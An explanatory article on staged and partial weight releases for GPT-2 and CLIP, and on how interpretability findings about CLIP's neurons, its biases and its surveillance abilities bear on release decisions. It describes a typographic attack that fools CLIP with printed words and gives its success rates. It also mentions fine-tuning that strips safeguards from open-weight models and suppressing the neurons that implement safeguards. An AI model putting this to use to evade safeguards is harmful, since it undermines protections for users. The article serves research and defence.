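# Partial weight releases and staged access for multimodal AI models, and the part interpretability findings play

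## What it means to release a model, and what interpretability can show

Partial weight releases and staged access let an AI developer make a model available without giving everyone all of it at once. In a partial release, the developer publishes only part of what it built, such as a smaller model. Under staged access, it keeps the model on its own servers and gradually gives more users access. Developers of multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one kind of data (usually text and images), have used both. Some have instead kept a model private, as Google did with its image generator Imagen in 2022, or published it for anyone to download, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion that year.

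Developers who withhold a model usually cite risk, and most of their evidence about risk comes from testing what the model does. Interpretability research examines what a model's internal parts represent and how they produce its output. It can reveal things that testing misses, but it is often unclear what a developer should conclude from them.

### Weights, and why publishing them is final

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs, and calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can freely download its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help and can also change it.

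Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, divide a model into datasets, code and weights, so a developer may publish the weights without the training data. They also separate the model from the system around it, which can include a user interface, usage logs and a content filter. This matters for safety because a filter on a company's server doesn't affect someone running the weights on their own computer. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo that. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is concerned about the few users determined to misuse a model, and points out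 that many others will lack the skill or the motive.

Publication is also irreversible. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and those people can share them through peer-to-peer networks (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Restricting downloads to approved users helps less than one might expect. Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA 1 in this way, and the weights leaked in March 2023.

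With hosted access, the developer can patch the model, limit how fast each user sends requests, block an account or shut the service down. Kapoor and colleagues qualify this with "in theory", since a developer first has to notice the misuse. Companies also regularly use this control to retire hosted models, and researchers then cannot repeat experiments that relied on them.

### From internal use to open weights

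In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, sorted the generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The table follows this classification.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | Google's Imagen |
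| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat interface | Midjourney |
| API (a connection for other software) | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Outsiders can audit and study a system more easily the further down the table it sits, and the developer finds it harder to control. The second row is a little odd, since staging describes a timetable and the others describe an amount of access. GPT-2 ended up downloadable. It helps to keep three terms apart:

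- **Partial release** means publishing part of what exists. In 2019 the company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM.
- **Staged release** means publishing the weights of a family of models one after another, usually smallest first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- **Staged access** means widening the group that may use a hosted model, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022.

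People who are allowed to download a model may not be able to afford the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed format, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost at least $200,000 upfront. A university group may therefore find a hosted model more accessible than one it can download.

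### GPT-2, the first staged release

GPT-2 handled only text, but its release in 2019 set the pattern for many later decisions about multimodal models. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. That February, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It withheld the large model's weights, the dataset and the training code, citing concern that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale." The possible abuses it listed included fake news articles, impersonation and automated phishing.

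OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time to discuss publication norms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said that month that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not withholding the model was right. It criticised hinting at dangers without backing up the hints.

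The four versions came out over nine months, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Synced (2019) dates the last release to November 5. OpenAI's early posts put the first three sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million. According to OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company spaced out the releases to allow time for risk and benefit analyses as the models grew.

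In practice, OpenAI used its experience with each smaller model to decide about releasing the next. Before releasing the 355M model in May, it looked at how people were using the first version, how easily each size produced coherent text, and how soon others would build something equivalent. It judged the 355M model riskier than the first but substantially less risky than the full one. In August, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774M model, or a finding by one of its four research partners, could still change its plan to publish the largest. OpenAI had given the partners that unreleased model to study, so they did not have to extrapolate entirely from smaller ones.

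Researchers at Cornell University supplied some of the most direct evidence by asking people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The score rose by 0.65 points between the first two models but only 0.19 between the last two, and in November OpenAI cited that small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. In earlier Cornell work, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI had said in August that such results made it more cautious. The two findings are compatible because the earlier work compared GPT-2 with human journalism, while the later work compared the full model with a smaller one already on the internet.

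Other results were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat. Its observation also rested on public use of only the smaller versions, because before November it had published no version of GPT-2 larger than the 774M model. Meanwhile, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger language models by November. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, to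 give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Added risk, misuse and bias

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including closed models and web search. Releasing a model that writes convincing phishing emails therefore adds little risk if criminals can already get equally good emails elsewhere.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea to misuse risk, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Bias can do harm without that intent, because a model may work worse for some groups of people or repeat a stereotype during ordinary use. OpenAI's February statement put "deceptive" and "biased" language in the same sentence, but the two risks can call for opposite decisions. Keeping a model on a server makes it easier to stop a propagandist but does not in itself make the model fairer, and Solaiman argues that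 systems built with fewer perspectives are more likely to perform unevenly across groups. Outside researchers can find such problems if they have access, but open weights may not be enough, because researchers also need the training data to learn whether a model amplifies a bias or merely copies it.

### Looking inside a model

OpenAI cited only behavioural evidence in its GPT-2 announcements. Even the "bias probes" it mentioned examined the model's output text. Interpretability instead starts from the activity inside the network.

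A neuron is a single unit in that network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to give one number, its activation, which changes with the input. If a neuron in an image model is active only for pictures of dogs, researchers may call it a dog neuron. A feature is any pattern of activity that represents a concept. The pattern may involve only one neuron, but it often spreads over many, and one neuron often takes part in several unrelated patterns. This makes it unreliable to interpret a model one neuron at a time.

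The easiest way to study a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. OpenAI's researchers did this with CLIP, the company's 2021 model that matches pictures to text. The method can mislead. If the top twenty images all show fire engines, the neuron might respond to fire engines, to large red objects or to ladders, and the collection may not contain an image that would distinguish between these possibilities.

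Feature visualisation gets around this by computing an image that excites the neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, holds the weights fixed, and uses calculus to find how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation. The researcher makes a small change in that direction and repeats, often hundreds of times. Without extra constraints, the result tends to be meaningless static that strongly excites the neuron, so researchers usually penalise noisy images. The picture might show repeated snouts and floppy ears. It can suggest what the neuron detects, but someone still has to interpret it, and it may exaggerate something that hardly matters in photographs.

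A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Suppose the question is whether a model's activity records that a photograph was taken indoors. The researcher collects labelled photographs, records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *h*, and fits a formula with one weight per number:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is the list of fitted weights and *b* is a constant. A score above zero counts as "indoors". If the formula does well on photographs that were not used to fit it, the layer contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label.

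Sparse autoencoders search without labels. Such an autoencoder is a small second network that takes the activations *h* and converts them into a much longer list *f*, perhaps tens of thousands of numbers, before rebuilding an approximation *ĥ* from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in the list, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each entry then corresponds to one understandable feature. They still have to name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one, which raises the fire-engine problem again. The reconstruction also loses some information that may matter.

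### Why neither kind of evidence is enough alone

A behavioural test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them would score well on any test set in which the wolves stand in snow, but inspecting the features behind its "wolf" output could expose the mistake. Deliberate deception would be even harder to catch from behaviour alone. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note that an honest model and a very skilfully deceptive one may behave alike, and they list interpretability as a possible way to tell them apart, though they label this use experimental.

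A probe can show that a model contains certain information, but not that the information affects the model's behaviour. For example, a probe may detect that a photograph was taken at night simply because brightness carries through from the pixels, while the later layers that decide whether it shows a cat may ignore that information completely. Some other tools are even less reliable and produce convincing explanations that barely depend on the model. Gipiškis and colleagues describe methods that highlight the edges of objects in an image regardless of which model they are supposed to explain. One check is to scramble the model's weights and run the method again, because an explanation that stays the same does not depend on those weights.

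To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to set the feature's activity to zero, or raise it, and see whether the output changes as predicted. This gives much stronger evidence than a probe, but it isn't conclusive. A large artificial change can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and when a feature is switched off, other parts of the network may compensate. The technique can also be misused, since someone who finds the neurons involved in a safeguard can try to reduce their activity.

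All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, and some need the weights. An ordinary user of a hosted model has neither. Only the developer can check its own claims about what the model contains, unless it makes special arrangements for outsiders.

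## What interpretability found inside CLIP

OpenAI announced CLIP (short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021. Given a picture and a piece of text, the model scores how well they match. It can't write or draw, but people can use the scores to sort or search photographs. OpenAI used CLIP to rank pictures from its first image generator, DALL·E, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

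Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described what a group at OpenAI had found in CLIP's individual neurons. The article appeared in the online journal Distill while the company was still deciding whether to release the larger versions of the model.

### Learning from captions

Most earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed set of categories. A classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection, can only assign an image to one of 1,000 categories. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead gathered 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs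 for each word or phrase. They described the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and said that CLIP had learned many social biases from them.

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. If we picture each list as an arrow, the similarity between a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

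The team first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because many captions could suit the same picture. Predicting which words appeared, in any order, was three times as efficient. Giving the model a batch of pictures and captions and training it to match each picture to its caption was four times as efficient again.

A batch contained 32,768 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Let *sᵢⱼ* be the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. For a batch of *N* pairs, training minimises

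*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*) ) + log( exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼᵢ*) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for picture *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right picture for caption *i*. The loss shrinks as these probabilities approach 1, so training pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others. Researchers call the loss "contrastive" because of this comparison.

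The scale factor has a large effect on how confident the model appears, because a high scale can turn a small difference in angle into a large difference in probability. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 and its only rival has 0.2. At the starting scale of about 14, the right caption gets a probability of about 81%. At 100, the highest scale the team allowed, it gets more than 99.99%.

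### A classifier from a typed list

Once CLIP is trained, a user can make a new classifier by typing a list of labels, such as "cat", "dog" and "bus". The text encoder converts each label into an arrow, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the classifier chooses the label whose arrow is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled example photographs. Typing "A photo of a dog." instead of "dog" helps because captions on the internet are rarely a single word. This change alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

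The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its labels. That matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

The same flexibility lets anyone build a classifier for a purpose that OpenAI never tested. Radford and colleagues gave the example of using CLIP to identify shoplifters in pictures from a department store. CLIP can only assign labels from the list it is given, and its percentages show only how well each label fits compared with the others. If the list includes "shoplifter" and no other label fits an ordinary customer better, CLIP will label that customer a shoplifter.

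### Reading the neurons

OpenAI trained eight CLIP models of different sizes. Five used a ResNet as the image encoder, and three used a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches. Goh and colleagues found similar kinds of neurons in CLIP models of several sizes but focused on RN50x4, the middle of the five ResNets. It took about four times as much computation as the smallest ResNet.

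"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examined a layer near the end of CLIP's image encoder, which has about 2,560 neurons in the RN50x4 model. The researchers used feature visualisation and collected the images that activated each neuron most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones each neuron responded to. This was informative because CLIP had learned to read text in images while learning to match images with captions.

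One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a comic. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported similar cells in the human brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues borrowed the term "multimodal neurons" for such neurons in CLIP. They identified neurons for people, places, emotions, religions, brands, art styles and holidays, among other subjects.

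Ordinary feature visualisation worked badly on such neurons. The computed image tended to jumble a face, a logo and some lettering together, or show just one of them. The team developed a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme. For faces, they trained a linear probe to distinguish photographs of faces from ordinary pictures. They then computed an image that excited the neuron while also moving towards what the probe classified as a face. This gave much clearer pictures, but steering towards a face tends to produce one, so the picture alone can't establish how much faces matter to that neuron.

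The team checked a sample of 50 neurons by hand and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which was recognisable, and 6% remained unexplained. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, these proportions would leave about 600 without a single clear meaning. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the researchers' own judgement of what counted as interpretable, which they based largely on the same visualisations and images.

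### Testing a neuron across its whole range

The images that activate a neuron most are rare, so they may not show much about how it usually behaves. Goh and colleagues therefore divided a neuron's range, from its most negative value to its most positive, into equal intervals. They ran images through the model until they had a fixed number for each interval, which took millions of images at the extremes. CLIP normally sets a neuron's negative values to zero, so the team recorded the values before that step to see what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it.

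Someone then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Without this blinding, a labeller who believed that a neuron detected a certain politician, and knew that a blurry picture had activated it strongly, might see him in the picture. The blinding was only partial, since the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind. The labels also depended heavily on the judgement of Nick Cammarata, a co-author, who sorted more than 1,500 images.

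The most detailed example was a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They sorted about 650 images, and over 90% of those that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, also activated it, but less strongly.

The team was surprised that images about Black and gay rights strongly suppressed this neuron. They had only four such images, so they took the top ten Google results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" without first looking at the activations. These twenty images, still a small sample, reliably pushed the neuron roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

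This method estimates what share of the images at a given activation show Trump, but not what share of Trump pictures activate the neuron. Most images produce activations near zero, so many pictures from a rare category could be among them and still hardly appear in the sample.

### Biased associations

Sampling images across the whole range of activations also changed the interpretation of a neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". The team sorted more than 400 images for this neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, which made it look like a geography neuron. At medium activations, which are much more common, the images were mostly about ethnicity.

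Another neuron responded to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that they weren't reading too much into one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared words across the whole layer:

1. They fed CLIP a picture of a word and recorded the activation of every neuron in the layer.
2. They subtracted the average activation for pictures of 10,000 English words.
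3. They calculated the cosine similarity between the results for different words.

"Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest value the team observed for any word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, but that number is almost meaningless because CLIP represents any two pictures of black text on a white background similarly. The 0.52 is good evidence that the association extends beyond one neuron. However, it comes from pictures of words, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP would mislabel a photograph of a Muslim person.

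The evidence about immigration is more limited. The team found an "illegal immigration" neuron that responded to Latin American countries, but gave no similarity figure for it. They warned that a neuron can respond weakly to part of a world map by accident, so they recommended checking that it responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there.

In the post it published alongside the article, OpenAI described the most disturbing example, a neuron that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. OpenAI compared this to earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models, which it considered unacceptable. The post included no measurements of the neuron and no experiment in which researchers switched it off to see what changed.

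A behavioural test by Radford and colleagues gives an idea of how often CLIP made this kind of error. They had it label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from labels for race and gender, four non-human labels and three labels related to crime. It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs. The rate was about 14% for people whom FairFace categorises as Black and under 8% for every other group.

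The neuron and the error rate suggest the same problem, but they probably come from different models. Goh and colleagues worked mainly on RN50x4, while Radford and colleagues used "CLIP" to mean their best-performing vision transformer unless they said otherwise. The error rates also depended on the list of labels. With the original list, CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of children aged three to nine. After the researchers added the label "child", this fell to 4.3%. The neuron would have responded to the same pictures whatever labels a user typed. A developer who finds it can therefore learn of a problem that a particular list hides, but not how often that problem will cause a wrong answer.

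Goh and colleagues also studied how neurons contribute to CLIP's choice of text. They took sentences such as "I feel jealous" and calculated which image neurons did most to produce a match. The result for jealousy was a combination of a "success" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron. The calculation simplified how CLIP works, so they tested each combination they published by giving the model a blank image, raising the activation of the most important neuron, and confirming that the score for the emotion word went up.

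Some of these combinations relied on sensitive characteristics. The one for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. This comes closer to showing biased behaviour than the existence of such neurons does, because it concerns how CLIP uses them. But the intervention covered only the most important neuron in each combination, which may not have been the sensitive one.

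A neuron for a sensitive subject isn't necessarily harmful. One CLIP neuron responded to hate speech and sexual content, and Goh and colleagues suggested that it might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They treated such neurons as a warning sign. These neurons are useful partly because they can reveal biases nobody has thought to test for. The team's example was a model that treats parents differently because a child's drawing is in the background.

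### The typographic attack

Many neurons responded to both an object and its written name, so Goh and colleagues tested whether writing on objects could fool CLIP. When they put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in the wrong answer than in its answer without the label.

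To measure how often printed words could mislead CLIP, researchers took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and printed a word on each one in the same eight places and the same style of lettering. CLIP originally gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua, more than any other category. With "pizza" printed across the picture, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

The team found some of the words by studying neurons. The neuron that responded to piggy banks, for instance, also responded to "price", "cheap" and "$". They found others through an automated search of ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked well as attacks. The table gives the results for four of the attacks.

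| Intended wrong answer | Printed text | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Studying neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Automated search | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Studying neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Studying neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

An attack succeeded if it changed CLIP's top answer to the intended wrong one. The team didn't count photographs that CLIP had already put in that category. CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the team added any text, so it could usually do the task. An attack could also succeed on the other photographs by replacing one wrong answer with another. The 95.4% is therefore the share of all photographs that CLIP moved to "waste container", not the share of correct answers that the attack overturned.

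Goh and colleagues also reported a headline success rate of 97%, with about 7% of the pixels changed. The 95.4% in the table is for linear probes trained on ImageNet's labels. Chelsea Voss, the author who investigated the attacks, also tested them on zero-shot classifiers, which use typed labels, and the 97% probably comes from those tests. The attack's success on both kinds of classifier is more informative than the small difference between the rates. Better typed labels would probably not solve the problem, because the word written in the image has already altered the activations that both classifiers use.

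Studying the neurons explained why the attack was possible but did not reliably show which words would work. Words chosen this way produced the strongest attack in the table and also the two weakest. The automated search needed only the model's answers, so someone without the weights could have run it. An attacker may not even need those answers, since pen and paper can be enough. Keeping CLIP on a server would therefore have done little to prevent these attacks, but it would have made it harder for outsiders to find the cause and work on a defence.

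Other attacks using visible objects had reached similar success rates. Adversarial patches, for example, are stickers that make a model mistake an object for something else, but an attacker has to compute their pattern. Typographic attacks are easier to carry out but work only on models that respond to written words. CLIP models were still vulnerable to them in 2025, according to *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), and researchers were still working on defences in July 2026, when *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) appeared.

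### Knowledge that no single neuron holds

CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one. The ability didn't break down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" either. The researchers concluded that the information must be spread across the activations in a more complicated way.

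A developer can learn something about a model by finding a neuron for a sensitive subject, but can't conclude from failing to find one that the model lacks the ability. The same applies to recognising faces, because CLIP represented most of the people it could identify through combinations of neurons rather than a neuron of their own.

Neurons with several meanings cause a different problem. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The words look alike, and Goh and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to distinguish them early in training and then learned more about each, though they couldn't rule out coincidence. Labelling this neuron "Philadelphia" after seeing a few images would miss much of what it does, and switching it off to remove one concept might damage the others.

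### The larger models

Goh and colleagues had difficulty making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, and they didn't know why. OpenAI published the weights of RN50x4 with the article but said that it was still determining "if and how" to release larger versions. It therefore had its most detailed interpretability evidence about the model it was publishing, and less about the larger ones it was still deciding whether to release.

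The evidence from RN50x4 applies only partly to larger CLIP models. The general finding probably applies, since the team found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined. Individual neurons are less predictable. Every model had a neuron for Australia, for example, but some had none for the United Kingdom. If RN50x4 has a neuron with a harmful association, a larger model may not have the same one, and it may have others that RN50x4 lacks, so researchers would have to examine the larger model itself.

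They could still have done much of that work, because feature visualisation isn't needed to collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly, test written words or sort images by activation. But they would have lost a useful way to interpret ambiguous neurons. In an older image model, researchers had found a neuron that responded to both cars and cats' heads. It might have been detecting a shape that the two share, such as round eyes and round headlights. Feature visualisation produced a complete cat's head as well as the metal and corners of a car, so the researchers concluded that the neuron responded to two separate things. Without such pictures, it would be harder to tell whether a worrying mixture of images reflects a biased association or a harmless visual resemblance.

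Researchers could still use behavioural tests to compare models of different sizes. Radford and colleagues tested how well several CLIP models could name celebrities in photographs, an ability relevant to surveillance. When choosing from 100 names, RN50x4 was right 52.8% of the time, the largest ResNet 56.4% and the largest vision transformer 59.2%. OpenAI could therefore estimate how much this ability grew between the model it was publishing and the ones it was holding back, even though its researchers understood much less about the neurons behind it.

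## How OpenAI released CLIP from January 2021 to April 2022

OpenAI published CLIP's weights in five batches over fifteen months. Radford and colleagues reported results for even the largest models when they introduced CLIP, so OpenAI chose to hold back models it had already trained. The table gives each model's total parameter count, including both the image and text encoders.

| Date | ResNet models | Vision transformers |
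|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50 (102 million) | ViT-B/32 (151 million) |
| March 2021 | RN101 (120 million), RN50x4 (178 million) | none |
| July 2021 | RN50x16 (291 million) | ViT-B/16 (150 million) |
| January 2022 | RN50x64 (623 million) | ViT-L/14 (428 million) |
| April 2022 | none | ViT-L/14@336px (428 million) |

OpenAI announced the March batch in a post. The Decoder's *New CLIP model aims to make Stable Diffusion even better* describes a staged release of the larger versions up to April 2022. The Hugging Face page for the last model, OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* (2022), dates from 22 April. The Hugging Face copy of OpenAI's *Model Card*, a short document about CLIP's purpose and limits, gives only one date, January 2021, for CLIP as a whole.

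Within each of the two designs, OpenAI published the less capable models first, though the more capable models didn't always have more parameters. ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 but divides a picture into square patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32. A picture 224 pixels across becomes 196 patches instead of 49, and accuracy on ImageNet rises from about 62% to 69%. ViT-L/14@336px, the best CLIP model OpenAI had, is ViT-L/14 with some extra training on larger pictures.

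### The statement of March 2021

In March 2021 OpenAI released the weights of two CLIP models, RN50x4 and RN101, on the same day it published its findings about biased associations in CLIP's neurons. It said the release was meant to help others do this kind of research. It also added pictures for every neuron in RN50x4 to Microscope, its online catalogue of neurons, so people could look at them without running the model.

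OpenAI expected CLIP's biases to remain whether people fine-tuned the model or used it as it was, and warned that some of the effects would be nearly invisible. Publishing a model with known biases can still make sense if the main aim is to let others study them, but it also lets anyone build a product on the model.

OpenAI hoped that outside research on the released models would "inform our own decision-making" about the larger ones. It didn't say what kind of finding would count for or against a release, or when it would decide. It also announced no arrangement like the one that had let research partners study the largest GPT-2 before its release. Outsiders could therefore examine only the smaller CLIP models, and what they learned about those models' neurons might not hold for ViT-L/14.

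### How CLIP labelled faces

OpenAI's main behavioural evidence came from one of the models it was withholding. In August 2021, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021) again reported the FairFace tests from the original CLIP paper and identified the model tested as ViT-L/14. All six authors did the work at OpenAI. Outsiders could repeat the tests on the smaller CLIP models, but they couldn't check the ViT-L/14 results until OpenAI published that model five months later.

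CLIP had 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen combined a gender with one of FairFace's seven race categories, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows how often CLIP chose a non-human or crime-related label.

| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
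| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP could give each photograph only one label, so a photograph labelled "gorilla" could not also count as "criminal", and the two columns are therefore not independent. The combined rates for Black, White and Indian faces are nearly the same, at between 30% and 32%, but the types of label differ. Non-human labels made up 47% of the offensive labels for Black faces, compared with 18% for White faces. The crime-related column alone would give the false impression that CLIP treated Black people better than White people.

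The low rates for East Asian faces may mean that CLIP had few harmful associations with those faces, or that the "East Asian" labels fitted them so well that no other label could score higher.

CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It gave them to about 18% of people under 20, compared with about 12% of those aged 20 to 60. Young people also had the highest rate of non-human labels, at 14%. The researchers therefore added the label "child", which lowered the combined rate of crime-related and non-human labels for teenagers as well as young children. The combined rate fell from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19, but only from 13.9% to 13.4% for people in their thirties.

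The new label therefore improved CLIP's results for children without changing the model. A developer who left it out would get the old results. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that CLIP's users need to learn to choose labels carefully. That is sensible advice, but it leaves much of the responsibility with users, who may not know which labels would expose a problem.

The team also tested photographs of members of the US Congress. This time they recorded every label that CLIP gave more than a set probability, not just its top choice. From a list of 300 occupations, with the threshold at 4%, the most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A user who sees only the top label might never see these low-probability ones, but they could affect a search engine that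 ranks thousands of pictures.

In another version, the researchers used labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. At the 4% threshold, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three terms for a newsreader.

Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed most of this. According to OpenAI's model card, CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 96% of faces in every race category, and the best and worst categories differed by less than two percentage points. A developer who looked only at that test would probably conclude that CLIP worked about equally well for everyone.

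### Surveillance tests

To test how useful CLIP might be for surveillance, Radford and colleagues gave it 515 images from outdoor security cameras. CLIP had to choose from at least six descriptions, such as an empty car park or a school campus, and picked the right one 91.8% of the time. They then added a description that was nearly right, for example one with a red car when the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right description for 40.7% of the images. On small details, such as whether someone was standing in a corner, it did little better than chance.

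CLIP was better at recognising famous faces. Agarwal and colleagues tested four models on 8,000 photographs of celebrities, using lists of possible names that varied in length.

| Model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% | March 2021 |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% | July 2021 |
| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% | January 2022 |
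| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% | January 2022 |

Random guessing from 2,000 names would be right 0.05% of the time, so even the weakest result is striking for a model not trained to recognise faces. Of the larger models, RN50x16 did slightly worse than RN50x4, which was already public, and ViT-L/14 was only about five or six points better. This suggests that withholding the larger models did little to limit access to face recognition. Specialised systems were also more accurate than any of these models.

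Agarwal and colleagues were more concerned about how easily CLIP lets someone without a suitable dataset build a classifier for an unusual purpose, including one that raises privacy problems. They also expected stronger models to need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with a name, which would extend the risk beyond celebrities. Their test could not measure this because its photographs showed people who appear often on the internet. Lighter-skinned faces were also over-represented.

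### What the tests and the neurons each revealed

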